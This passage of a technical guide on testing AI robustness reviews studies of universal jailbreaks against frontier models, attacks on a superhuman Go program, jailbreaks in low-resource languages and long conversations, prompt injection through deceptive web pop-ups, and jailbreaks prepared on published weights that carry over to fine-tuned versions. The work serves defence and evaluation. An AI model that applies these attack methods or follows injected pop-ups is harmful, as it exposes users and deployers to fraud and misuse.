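A better unit is the whole campaign, in which an attacker starts from nothing and spends its full budget. If a developer runs 30 separate campaigns of 800 queries each and none succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 9.5% per campaign. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 campaigns with no successes, or 240,000 queries. Even then, the bound applies only to attackers who search in the same way, so it doesn't cover a person with a new idea.

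### Universal jailbreaks in leading models

A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker who has found one can keep using it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the institute, a government body, had found one for every system it tested. Its experts took very different amounts of time to do so:

| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
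|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row is the institute's best evidence of progress. An already public jailbreak broke the older model, while breaking the newer one took a new and complicated attack. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's testing team, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The hours measure specialists' work and depend on which attacks the team already knew. Davies also expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

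The AI Security Institute's results from 2026 fit that expectation. In February, its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had produced universal jailbreaks against the filters around Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5, for about $330 and $210 respectively. Those sums leave out months of development, and the accounts used in the OpenAI test were not subject to the usual bans. In May, the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

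FAR.AI's results from July are more mixed. Timm and colleagues broke published jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 assembled by an experienced tester. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, including biological weapons and hacking.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
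|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal. It improved on its predecessor, Grok 4.3, in biology, where universal expert attacks fell from ten to none, but in the other four areas it did no better or worse. So the effort needed to break a model has risen a great deal at some developers and hardly at all at others.

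The zeros come from static attacks, which did not change in response to the target. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive search because it would have cost too much across so many requests. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound only on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search with this toolkit, and an adaptive attacker might pay less.

The 1,000 attacks were close to a random sample, so the rule of dividing 3 by the number of attempts applies fairly well. It gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of universal jailbreaks among all the attacks the toolkit can build. The toolkit can build over 100 million attacks, so even 300,000 universal jailbreaks would be consistent with finding none in the sample.

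The judge's misses could also have kept some effective attacks from being counted. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above 75%. They can't be spread that evenly, given how many attacks passed on Grok 4.5, but an attack that worked on 80% of requests could easily have scored too low to count.

Timm and colleagues tested all these models through their developers' own services, with filters on, so a developer that hands over weights can't rely on the same result. The institute's figure of 20 minutes for an open-weight model is more relevant there. The institute attributes that weakness partly to how easily attackers can remove trained-in refusals and switch off any filters.

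## Testing attack types and input channels that training left out

The adaptive attackers in the previous section mostly searched for better attacks of the kind the defence was meant to stop. An attacker can also use a kind of input that the perturbation set S did not include. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) calls an attacker unforeseen if it can make every change the developer trained against and some others.

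Searching S more thoroughly doesn't expose this weakness. A tester who runs PGD for a million steps within the usual pixel limit will never produce a rotated photo. Similarly, the invented bank's supplier could test millions of English chat messages and learn nothing about how the model handles the scanned letters that the bank later lets customers upload.

### Snow, fog and warped images

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 image classifiers, most of them against a single kind of attack, and tested them against eight kinds. Three limited the size of the change in the usual ways (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1). The others warped the image, altered it in its compressed JPEG form, or covered it with fog, snow or patterned noise. The attacker optimised each distortion, for example by choosing the brightness of the snowflakes.

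Some attacks are stronger than others, so the researchers scored each model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by models trained on that attack. A score of 100 means that a model does as well as the best model trained on the attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks, leaving out ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

| Largest change per value in ℓ∞ training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score against six other attacks |
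|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

ℓ∞ training with a small perturbation limit makes a model more robust to all the attacks. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 would increase the model's ℓ∞ test score by 17 points, but it would also lower clean accuracy by more than nine points and make the model less robust to the other attacks on average. A developer who ran only the ℓ∞ test would not detect either loss.

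Training against ℓ2 attacks did better, with an average score of up to 50.7. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks together took twice the compute and raised the score to only 50.9. AugMix, which uses no attacks, mixes random everyday distortions into the training images. It raised another classifier's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. That gain is small compared with adversarial training's, but AugMix adds almost no compute.

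In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, a partly new team, published a much larger version of the study under the same title. They built 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and chose eight as the main test for models trained on the full ImageNet set. They report plain accuracy averaged over those eight attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack | Average under eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
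| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measurable resistance to the ℓ∞ attack, yet it withstands the unforeseen attacks almost twice as often as the ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The comparison is a bit unfair to adversarial training, since ConvNeXt-V2-large is a newer design and was trained on more data. Even so, a developer can't use ℓ∞ robustness to predict which of two different models will better resist a new kind of attack.

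Accuracy also varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The hardened ViT-base classifies 52.6% of images correctly under the JPEG attack, but only 8.1% when the attacker overlays coloured polygons.

### Why resisting one attack can weaken a model against another

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) explains part of this with an example that Tsipras and colleagues had used for clean accuracy. In the example, a classifier can rely on one dependable feature, which equals +1 or −1, or on many weak hints.

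Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak hints, each with an average of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. Now consider two attackers:

- The ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This moves the average sum from 300 to −300, so a classifier that relies on the hints is nearly always wrong. The dependable feature only falls from 1 to 0.94.
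- The ℓ1 attacker can change the features by a total of 2. This barely affects the sum, but it is exactly enough to turn the dependable feature from 1 into −1.

A classifier that relies on the dependable feature withstands the ℓ∞ attacker but fails against the ℓ1 attacker, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the less dependable features.

Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't help. Suppose the two classes are cats and dogs. After the ℓ∞ attack, a typical cat has a dependable feature that indicates "cat" and hints that indicate "dog". After the ℓ1 attack, a typical dog has the same combination. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so it must get one of them wrong. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in this example any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, so none does better than always answering "cat".

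Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images aren't this simple, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a milder conflict. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was 71.0% accurate against them, but 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose the stronger of an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 attack for each image. Training a network on the stronger attack for each image raised the second figure to 61.1%. Without any conflict, it could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on ℓ1 attacks alone.

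Training on both kinds of attack recovered most of the loss, but it sacrificed about five points of accuracy and required computing a second attack at every step. That trade is worthwhile if the developer knows which second attack to add. The training protects less well against an attacker who combines the two. A network trained on both ℓ∞ changes and small rotations was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to pick one, but 56.0% accurate when the attacker could apply a bit of each.

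### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

Go programs should be easy to defend. Players capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The best programs play far better than any human, and a stronger defence doesn't have to make them worse at ordinary play. Anyone can download the networks of KataGo, the strongest public Go program, and build one into a product, so an attacker can practise on the same network.

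Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search (looking ahead before each move), and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker against the patched program.

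The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, because KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. The attacker won all 1,048 test games when the patched program played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 95.7% of games. Against the original program at ten million positions per move, it won 72%. The attack used less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

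The attacking program loses to amateurs at Go. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

FAR.AI and its collaborators then examined whether anyone could fix the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

1. KataGo's developer had begun to start a small share of training games from hand-written ring positions, at first 0.08% of them and later a few tenths of a percent.
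2. The researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each defence round, 18% of the games were against the attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play.
3. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, in case the patches caused the blind spot. This meant training a new program from scratch, which took 563 GPU-days and reached the level of top human players.

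The first two defences worked against the attacks that they had trained on. KataGo with the hand-written positions never lost to the original ring attacker, and the nine-round version lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attackers it had already met. New attackers did much better:

| Defence | New attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
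| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers needed little computing compared with the programs they beat. The gift attacker used 6% as much as its target, the separately trained ring attacker used under 5%, and the final attacker in the series used 26%.

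Only the gift attack was a new kind of attack. It induces KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops KataGo from recapturing. The other attackers all used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside them. A person who understands one ring attack can defend against the others without much trouble, but training KataGo on some rings did not reliably protect it against the rest. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, even though that attacker had never played against it before.

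The legal moves never changed, so these attackers stayed within the rules that the defenders expected. But training covers only the positions that come up in it, and a developer who treats "ring attacks" as a single category can easily overestimate how much of that category its training has covered.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the nine-round version examined 512 positions per move, already well above the 64 at which KataGo becomes superhuman. At 4,096 positions the attacker won only 4%, and more training didn't help it. A deployer who runs the program on a phone with little search therefore gets much less protection from the same weights than one who runs it on a large server.

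Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make KataGo robust. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Faster ways of generating varied attacks, possibly including latent adversarial training, could lower that ratio. For now, the result is discouraging for harder settings such as chatbots, where no rules limit the attacker's moves.

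### Other languages and longer conversations

A developer that trains a language model on single English messages leaves out most of what users can send. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu, and translated the answers back. GPT-4 helped with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with under 1% in English. The attacker had several tries per request in the translated test, which exaggerates the gap but does not account for all of it.

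Longer conversations cause a similar problem. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack hardened models over several messages. These attacks succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single-message attacks had single-digit success rates against the same defences. Because the test both replaced automated attacks with human ones and used more messages, it can't show how much of the difference comes from the length of the conversation.

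Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful because it is easy to repeat. A tester can send the same harmful requests in the form that training used and in another form, then compare the success rates.

### Web pages and tools that the deployer adds

Giving a chatbot tools changes its inputs even if the user's request stays the same. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) asked models to carry out 100 harmful tasks in a web browser. Models that refused such requests in a chat often attempted the tasks as agents. When people reworded the requests, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 tasks and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. Both models are now old, and the study tested jailbreaks, in which the user is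 the attacker.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested prompt injection through web pages in November 2026. They put a pop-up on copies of ten websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC. Each pop-up looked like a routine message, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, and had one button that started a file download, opened a fake sign-in page or asked for a permission. The link behind the button did not appear on the screen.

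The team combined six pop-ups, three outcomes and ten websites to make 180 pages for each of two kinds of agent. Browser-use agents get a screenshot and a list of the buttons and fields on the page, while computer-use agents get only the screenshot. Both ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, and had an ordinary task such as finding the cheapest hotel. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested the file, typed into the fake sign-in page or granted the permission before a defence stopped it. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 89.3% of runs with the browser-use agent and 92.0% with the computer-use agent.

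The team also ran pop-ups from an older benchmark, which openly state the malicious task. The two sets of pages make it possible to separate the effect of a new kind of attack from the effect of a better search. These are the success rates against the browser-use agent:

| Defence | Openly malicious pop-ups | Routine-looking pop-ups | Routine-looking pop-ups, adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
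| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Before the attacker adapted anything, WARD-2B stopped every openly malicious pop-up but almost none of the routine-looking ones. Adapting the pages over up to ten rounds added only five points, whereas with SnapGuard, adaptation caused most of the damage. A developer who tested WARD-2B only on openly malicious pop-ups could still have missed its main weakness, even with an excellent adaptive search.

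The first column understates how often the openly malicious pop-ups misled the undefended agent. The agent tried to follow their instructions in 98.8% of runs, but often failed to complete them because they required several steps, such as editing a file after uploading it. The plain borders of the screenshots triggered most of SnapGuard's alarms, so some of its protection was accidental. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

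Across all the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent. The pages also worked on agents built on two other models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. (These were pages that had already worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs, so the rates for a random page would be lower.)

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0% for both agents, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for the browser-use agent and to 38.9% for the computer-use agent. The retrained model seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Zhang and colleagues don't mention keeping any attack pages out of the retraining, so the 0% may not hold for new attack pages.

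The benchmark tests defences placed around a model, not hardened models like Meta SecAlign. Better training might well help an agent ignore pop-ups unrelated to its task. But a computer-use agent can't see where a button leads, and a real notice about an expired session may look identical to a fake one. If nothing in the agent's input distinguishes the two, training can't teach it to tell them apart, so the deployer has to supply the missing information or limit what the agent's tools may do.

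### Holding out whole families of attacks

A developer can estimate how badly its model will handle unforeseen attacks by leaving some known attacks out of training. It sorts its attacks into families, trains a model on all but one, and tests the model on the one left out. Repeating this for each family shows how much protection carries over to families the model wasn't trained on.

Three success rates are needed for each family: a for the model before hardening, b for the model hardened without that family, and c for the model hardened with it. The drop in protection from leaving the family out is b − c, and the share of protection that carries over is

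(a − b) / (a − c)

Suppose the bank's supplier tests instructions hidden in scanned documents. These attacks succeed 60% of the time before hardening, 10% after training that includes them and 45% after training that leaves them out. Leaving them out shrinks the reduction in attack success from 50 points to 15, so only 30% of the protection carries over. With 100 test cases per model, the 35-point difference is uncertain by about 11 points either way, which is accurate enough to show a serious problem.

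The scores from Kang and colleagues allow a similar rough calculation. If a score of 100 represents direct training on each attack, the best ℓ2 training gave about 43% of the available protection against the six other attacks, and the heaviest ℓ∞ training gave about 21%.

The result depends on how the developer groups attacks into families. If it holds out five of 50 similar jailbreak templates, near-copies remain in the training set and the test will overstate the model's robustness. It is better to split attacks by how they work and how they reach the model, using differences such as language, conversation length, and whether the attack arrives in an image, web page or tool result. The Go experiments are a reason to hold out some variants within each family too, since KataGo failed on new rings after training on many others. The developer should also test harmless inputs in every held-out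 form, or it could mistake a model that rejects all scanned letters for a robust one.

Training a separate model for each held-out family is expensive, so a developer might do it only with a smaller model, or hold out only the two or three families it considers most like future attacks. The model it releases should still train on every family. The drop on held-out families then suggests that the released model may also do worse against the next unknown attack, which could differ from the known families more than they differ from each other.

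The bank can run a simpler version without training anything. It can put the same harmless instruction, such as to add a particular word to the reply, into a payment reference, a web page, a scanned letter and a tool result, and count how often the assistant follows it in each. If the assistant follows it 2% of the time in payment references and 40% in scanned letters, the developer's training probably didn't cover scanned letters, and the bank should keep them away from any assistant that can move money.

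## Assessing attackers who can study a released copy

If the developer has published the model behind a deployer's product, an attacker can use a downloaded copy to develop most of the attack. Suppose the invented bank's assistant is a fine-tuned version of a model that anyone can download. An attacker can download that model, write mock account tools and fill them with made-up transactions. The attacker can then try thousands of payment references on the copy, inspecting the model's internal values and adjusting the wording each time.

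Nobody counts the outsider's attempts on the released copy or closes an account because of them. Once a payment reference works reliably on the copy, the outsider sends it to a real customer with a one-cent payment. The bank's query limits don't help, because the attack reaches its assistant only once. The attack may still fail, since the bank's fine-tuning and compression changed the model's weights. The bank's safety therefore depends partly on how much those changes disrupt an attack prepared on the copy.

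### Why attacks carry over

The linear classifier described earlier has weights 1.3 and −0.7. Lowering the first coordinate of the input (1, 0.4) by 0.6 and raising the second by 0.6 flips its answer.

Suppose a deployer fine-tunes this classifier and its private weights become 1.2 and −0.5. The same change lowers the private score from 1.0 to −0.02, so the answer flips again. Because the weights kept their signs, the change that lowers the public classifier's score the most also lowers the private classifier's score the most, so the attacker doesn't need to know the private weights. Against an unrelated classifier with weights 0.4 and 0.9, the change would raise the score from 0.76 to 1.06, making the answer harder to flip.

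In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role of the weights. Let g_r be this gradient for the released model and g_p for the private one. If the attacker moves the input a small distance ε in the direction that raises the released model's loss fastest, the private model's loss rises by about

ε · ‖g_p‖ · cos(g_r, g_p)

The cosine between the released and private models' gradients is 1 if they point the same way, in which case the attacker does as well as someone with the private weights. It is near 0 if their directions are unrelated. Fine-tuning starts from the released weights and often moves them only slightly, so the gradients tend to stay similar. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured this cosine for pairs of image classifiers. It was a better predictor of how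 well attacks transferred than the similarity of the models' outputs or activations.

### Jailbreaks prepared on a published language model

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested the same idea on chat models. In their scenario, a distributor publishes a model, a victim fine-tunes it on private data, and an attacker tries to jailbreak the victim's version. The attacker has the published weights and knows that the victim started from them, but doesn't know the victim's data or training settings and can't send test queries to the fine-tuned model.

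The researchers fine-tuned eight published models on five tasks each, covering general instructions, code and mathematics. They prepared one jailbreak for each of 100 harmful requests. Their attack uses other fine-tuned copies of the same model to learn which jailbreaks tend to survive fine-tuning, then uses the published model to search for prompts of that kind. For comparison, they ran GCG on the published model without this guidance.

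The table gives the share of requests for which the prompt worked. In the last two columns, a prompt counts only if it worked on both the published model and the private version, and the share is averaged over the five private versions.

| Published model | Guided attack on the published model | Guided attack, carried over | GCG, carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 69.6% | 24.4% |
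| Llama 2 13B | 82% | 62.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 75.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100% | 89.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 71.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 67.2% | 24.4% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 99% | 85.6% | 39.6% |

Without a jailbreak, the private models refused nearly all the requests. The guided attack did better on every family than GCG did with full access to the private weights, so keeping those weights secret gave little protection. (Another method, AutoDAN, did better still on four of the eight families when it had the private weights.)

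Some of the successful attacks produced answers of limited use to an attacker. Two people read 50 of the answers that the automatic judge had counted as harmful, all from one private version of Llama 2 7B. They found specific, usable content in 37 and vague or incomplete content in the other 13. If that sample is typical, the guided attack got usable content for about half of the requests to that model.

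### The model's own ancestor against unrelated models

GCG prompts prepared on a model's own ancestor transferred better than those prepared on unrelated models. In one comparison attack, Tan and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together and tried the resulting prompts on every family. The prompts worked 40.2% of the time on private versions of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.6% to 21.8% on the other families. The lowest rate was for Llama 2 13B, which comes from the same developer and generation. This suggests that descending from the same weights matters more than having the same developer, although Llama 2 13B also resisted most of the other attacks well.

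Ancestry mattered less for the guided attack. The matching ancestor was usually the best source, but many mismatched pairs still had success rates above 60%. Llama 2 13B was a poor source, with an average success rate of about 37% on other families. An attacker who guesses the wrong ancestor may therefore still succeed, and keeping a model private still leaves it exposed to attacks prepared on other companies' models.

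### How far the result applies

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the models only lightly. They trained each model for one pass over a dataset of 8,000 to 80,000 examples at a low learning rate, which took about 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter model. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes only for Llama 2 7B on one dataset, and the transfer rate stayed about the same. For two 70-billion-parameter models, they trained only small added components and left the original weights frozen. The transfer rates for those models were 52% to 64%, and full fine-tuning could lower them.

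Training on the invented bank's 50,000 chats would be about the same size as the training jobs in the study, so the study's light training is a fair match for a deployer like the bank, but not for a company that trains a published model heavily for months. The bank's compression wouldn't help much either, since storing the private models in 4-bit form left the transfer rates between 57% and 82%, close to the rates without compression. Further training on human preferences lowered the rates somewhat, to between 54% and 76%.

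All eight models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers had given them ordinary safety training. When the researchers added circuit breakers, the guided attack still transferred 48% to 67% of the time. They did not test current models, which may better resist the initial search on the published copy.

### A secret change to the weights

Tan and colleagues also propose a defence that the deployer applies before fine-tuning. It uses a secret key to reorder units inside the network and rescale parts of the attention layers without changing any output. Fine-tuning then starts from different weights. The defence cut the guided attack's transfer rate to between 16% and 34%, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

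It is not obvious how rearranging a model would protect it. A rearranged model that gives exactly the same outputs has the same jailbreaks, so any protection has to arise during fine-tuning. Reordering the units alone shouldn't affect fine-tuning, because standard training treats units the same regardless of their position. Rescaling can affect it, since it changes how far each weight moves at a given learning rate. If rescaling is the source of the protection, a deployer might get some of the same benefit by changing its training settings. Another team needs to check the result.

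The defence also depends on the key and the private weights staying secret. When the researchers simulated an attacker who guessed keys at random, the best of ten guesses had a transfer rate of about 30% on average, and each guess took roughly 12 GPU-hours. They acknowledge that someone with the protected weights could work out a close substitute for the key. The developer can recommend this defence to the bank but can't apply it by publishing one set of weights for everyone.

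### A small published model and a large private one

The published model can also be derived from the private one. A company may keep its large model on a server and put a compressed version on users' phones, where anyone can extract it. Hong and colleagues tested an attack on this setup with 19 pairs of image classifiers. The attacker used the small model's gradient as a first guess and corrected it by querying the server up to 4,000 times per image.

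These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255 per value. (The averages apparently count a failed attack as 4,000 queries.)

| What the attacker starts with | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 28% | 3,047 |
| Its own model of the same design | 82% | 864 |
| Published copy stored in 8 bits | 100% | 14 |
| Published copy with about half the weights removed | 100% | 15 |
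| Published smaller model trained to imitate the server's outputs | 85% | 752 |
| Published compact model of another design, trained separately | 67% | 1,508 |

Hong and colleagues define the increase in vulnerability as the attacker's success rate with the published model minus the rate without it. For the 8-bit copy, the increase is 72 percentage points over having no model, but only 18 points over an attacker who trains their own model. That attacker still needs about 60 times as many queries as one with the copy, which matters if the server limits queries. The 18 points may be an underestimate, because CIFAR-10 is public and a real attacker often wouldn't have similar training data.

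The small models that are cheapest to make are therefore the riskiest to publish. Training a separate small model gives the attacker less help, but costs more and usually produces a less accurate model.

Attack success differed sharply between two commercial services. The small and large models from Amazon's SageMaker Edge were functionally identical, and attacks succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. Against Google's AutoML, attacks that used an approximate reconstruction of the on-device model succeeded 20% of the time, no better than the 23% without it. The file format hid the gradients, and the server accepted only whole-number pixel values, so small changes to an image can be lost in rounding. A more skilled attacker might do better with the same file.

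### Making the published copy less useful to attackers

The researchers' defence, similarity unpairing, trains the small model to stay accurate while its gradients point away from the server model's. It minimises

ordinary loss + λ · cos(g_server, g_device)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise similar gradients. On an uncompressed CIFAR-10 model, this lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 15% without hurting accuracy. A λ ten times larger cut accuracy to 72% and let the attack succeed 97% of the time, so more of the penalty isn't necessarily better.

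A model for phones also has to be small, and the defence worked less well on compressed copies. For the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, the attack's success rate fell to 74% and the average number of queries rose to 1,132, which is slightly better for the defender than when attackers train their own model. On ImageNet, attacks using the compressed copies still succeeded 97% to 99% of the time, with an average of 64 to 240 queries. Attackers who trained their own model succeeded 87% of the time and needed 650 queries. Publishing the treated copy still helped attackers considerably, although the researchers think longer training could narrow the difference.

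Hardening the server model before compressing it is not enough either. When Hong and colleagues did this with adversarial training, it reduced the harm an attacker could do. But attacks prepared on the 8-bit or pruned copies, without querying the server model, still caused 80% to 100% as much accuracy loss as attacks prepared on the server model itself. Attacks that also used queries succeeded 53% to 64% of the time, compared with about 25% when the published model had a different design.

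These experiments cover only image classifiers. Google's downloadable Gemini Nano and its larger server models might be a comparable pair, but nobody can estimate the risk from the CIFAR-10 figures.

### Training against attacks from other models

Ensemble adversarial training prepares a model for transfer attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) replaced half the images in each training batch with attacked ones. They generated the attacks for some batches on the model being trained, and for others on one of several already trained models with fixed weights. A model can learn to make one-step attacks on itself ineffective without becoming robust, but it can't weaken attacks generated on another model.

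They tested the result with attacks prepared on three models that they had kept out of training. These are the accuracy figures for one ImageNet design, with changes of up to 16/256 per value:

| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack on the model itself | Worst attack from a held-out model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Adversarial, own attacks only | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
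| Ensemble adversarial | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

The model trained only on its own attacks scores best if the developer tests it with more of those attacks, but it does worse than the ensemble-trained model against attacks generated on other models. Ensemble training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point, and it also protected against attacks from source models that weren't used in training.

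The model's robustness extended less well to better attack methods. In a 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transfer attack cut its accuracy to 22%. This is consistent with their theory, which limits the error only if the new attacker is not much stronger on average than those used in training. They add that training on multi-step attacks has since surpassed their method.

The protection also doesn't cover an attacker who has a copy of the defended model. Tramèr and colleagues found that stronger attacks designed with a model's own weights succeeded about as often against an ensemble-trained model as against one trained only on attacks generated from itself. A developer that publishes a model hardened this way therefore gives attackers a much better source model than they had before.

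The method suits a private model better. The bank, for example, could prepare attacks on the published ancestor and include them in its fine-tuning data. Tan and colleagues came closest to testing this when they added 1,000 harmful requests with refusals to the fine-tuning data, which lowered the guided attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B only from 69.6% to 66.6%. Adding attacks prepared on the ancestor might have worked better.

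### Secrecy and open release

People who favour open release reply that secrecy is weak protection, and the evidence supports them on several points. Tan and colleagues cite work that identified a deployed model's ancestor with over 90% accuracy just by querying it, and some companies name the ancestor in their marketing. Jailbreaks developed on unrelated public models often work on deployed models too. A bank therefore takes a considerable risk if it relies on keeping its choice of model secret.

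Open release can also help defenders. Tramèr and colleagues published their model after it won the first round of a 2017 competition, and most of the leading final entries built on it. One entry randomly altered each image before passing it to the published model. It stayed at least 53.6% accurate against every submitted attack, including attacks designed using the published model's weights. The overall winner was more accurate on average, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% on some attacks.

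Even weak secrecy can be useful, mainly because it gives the defender time and a chance to detect the attack before it succeeds. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, publishing an 8-bit copy cut the number of queries an attacker needed from thousands to about 14. A service can notice thousands of odd queries and block the account, but 14 look like ordinary use.

Finding faults is also useful only if someone can fix them. The competition's entrants could submit a new defence in the next round, but a fix for a released model doesn't protect deployers until they install it and repeat their fine-tuning. Until then, attackers can exploit the published fault in any descendant that still has it. The case for open release is therefore strongest where deployers update quickly, and weaker for a bank that changes its model once a year.

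### What to measure before publishing

Before publishing one member of a model family, a developer should estimate how much the release would help someone attack the others. The developer can't test its deployers' private models, but it can make stand-ins by fine-tuning several copies on different tasks, some lightly and some heavily, and compressing a few. If it runs a larger model on its own servers, it should test that too.

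Testers then prepare attacks with full access to the candidate and try them on the other models. They should also prepare attacks on the models an attacker can already get, including earlier releases from the same family, and spend the same effort on each. The added risk is

success rate using the candidate − success rate using the best source already public

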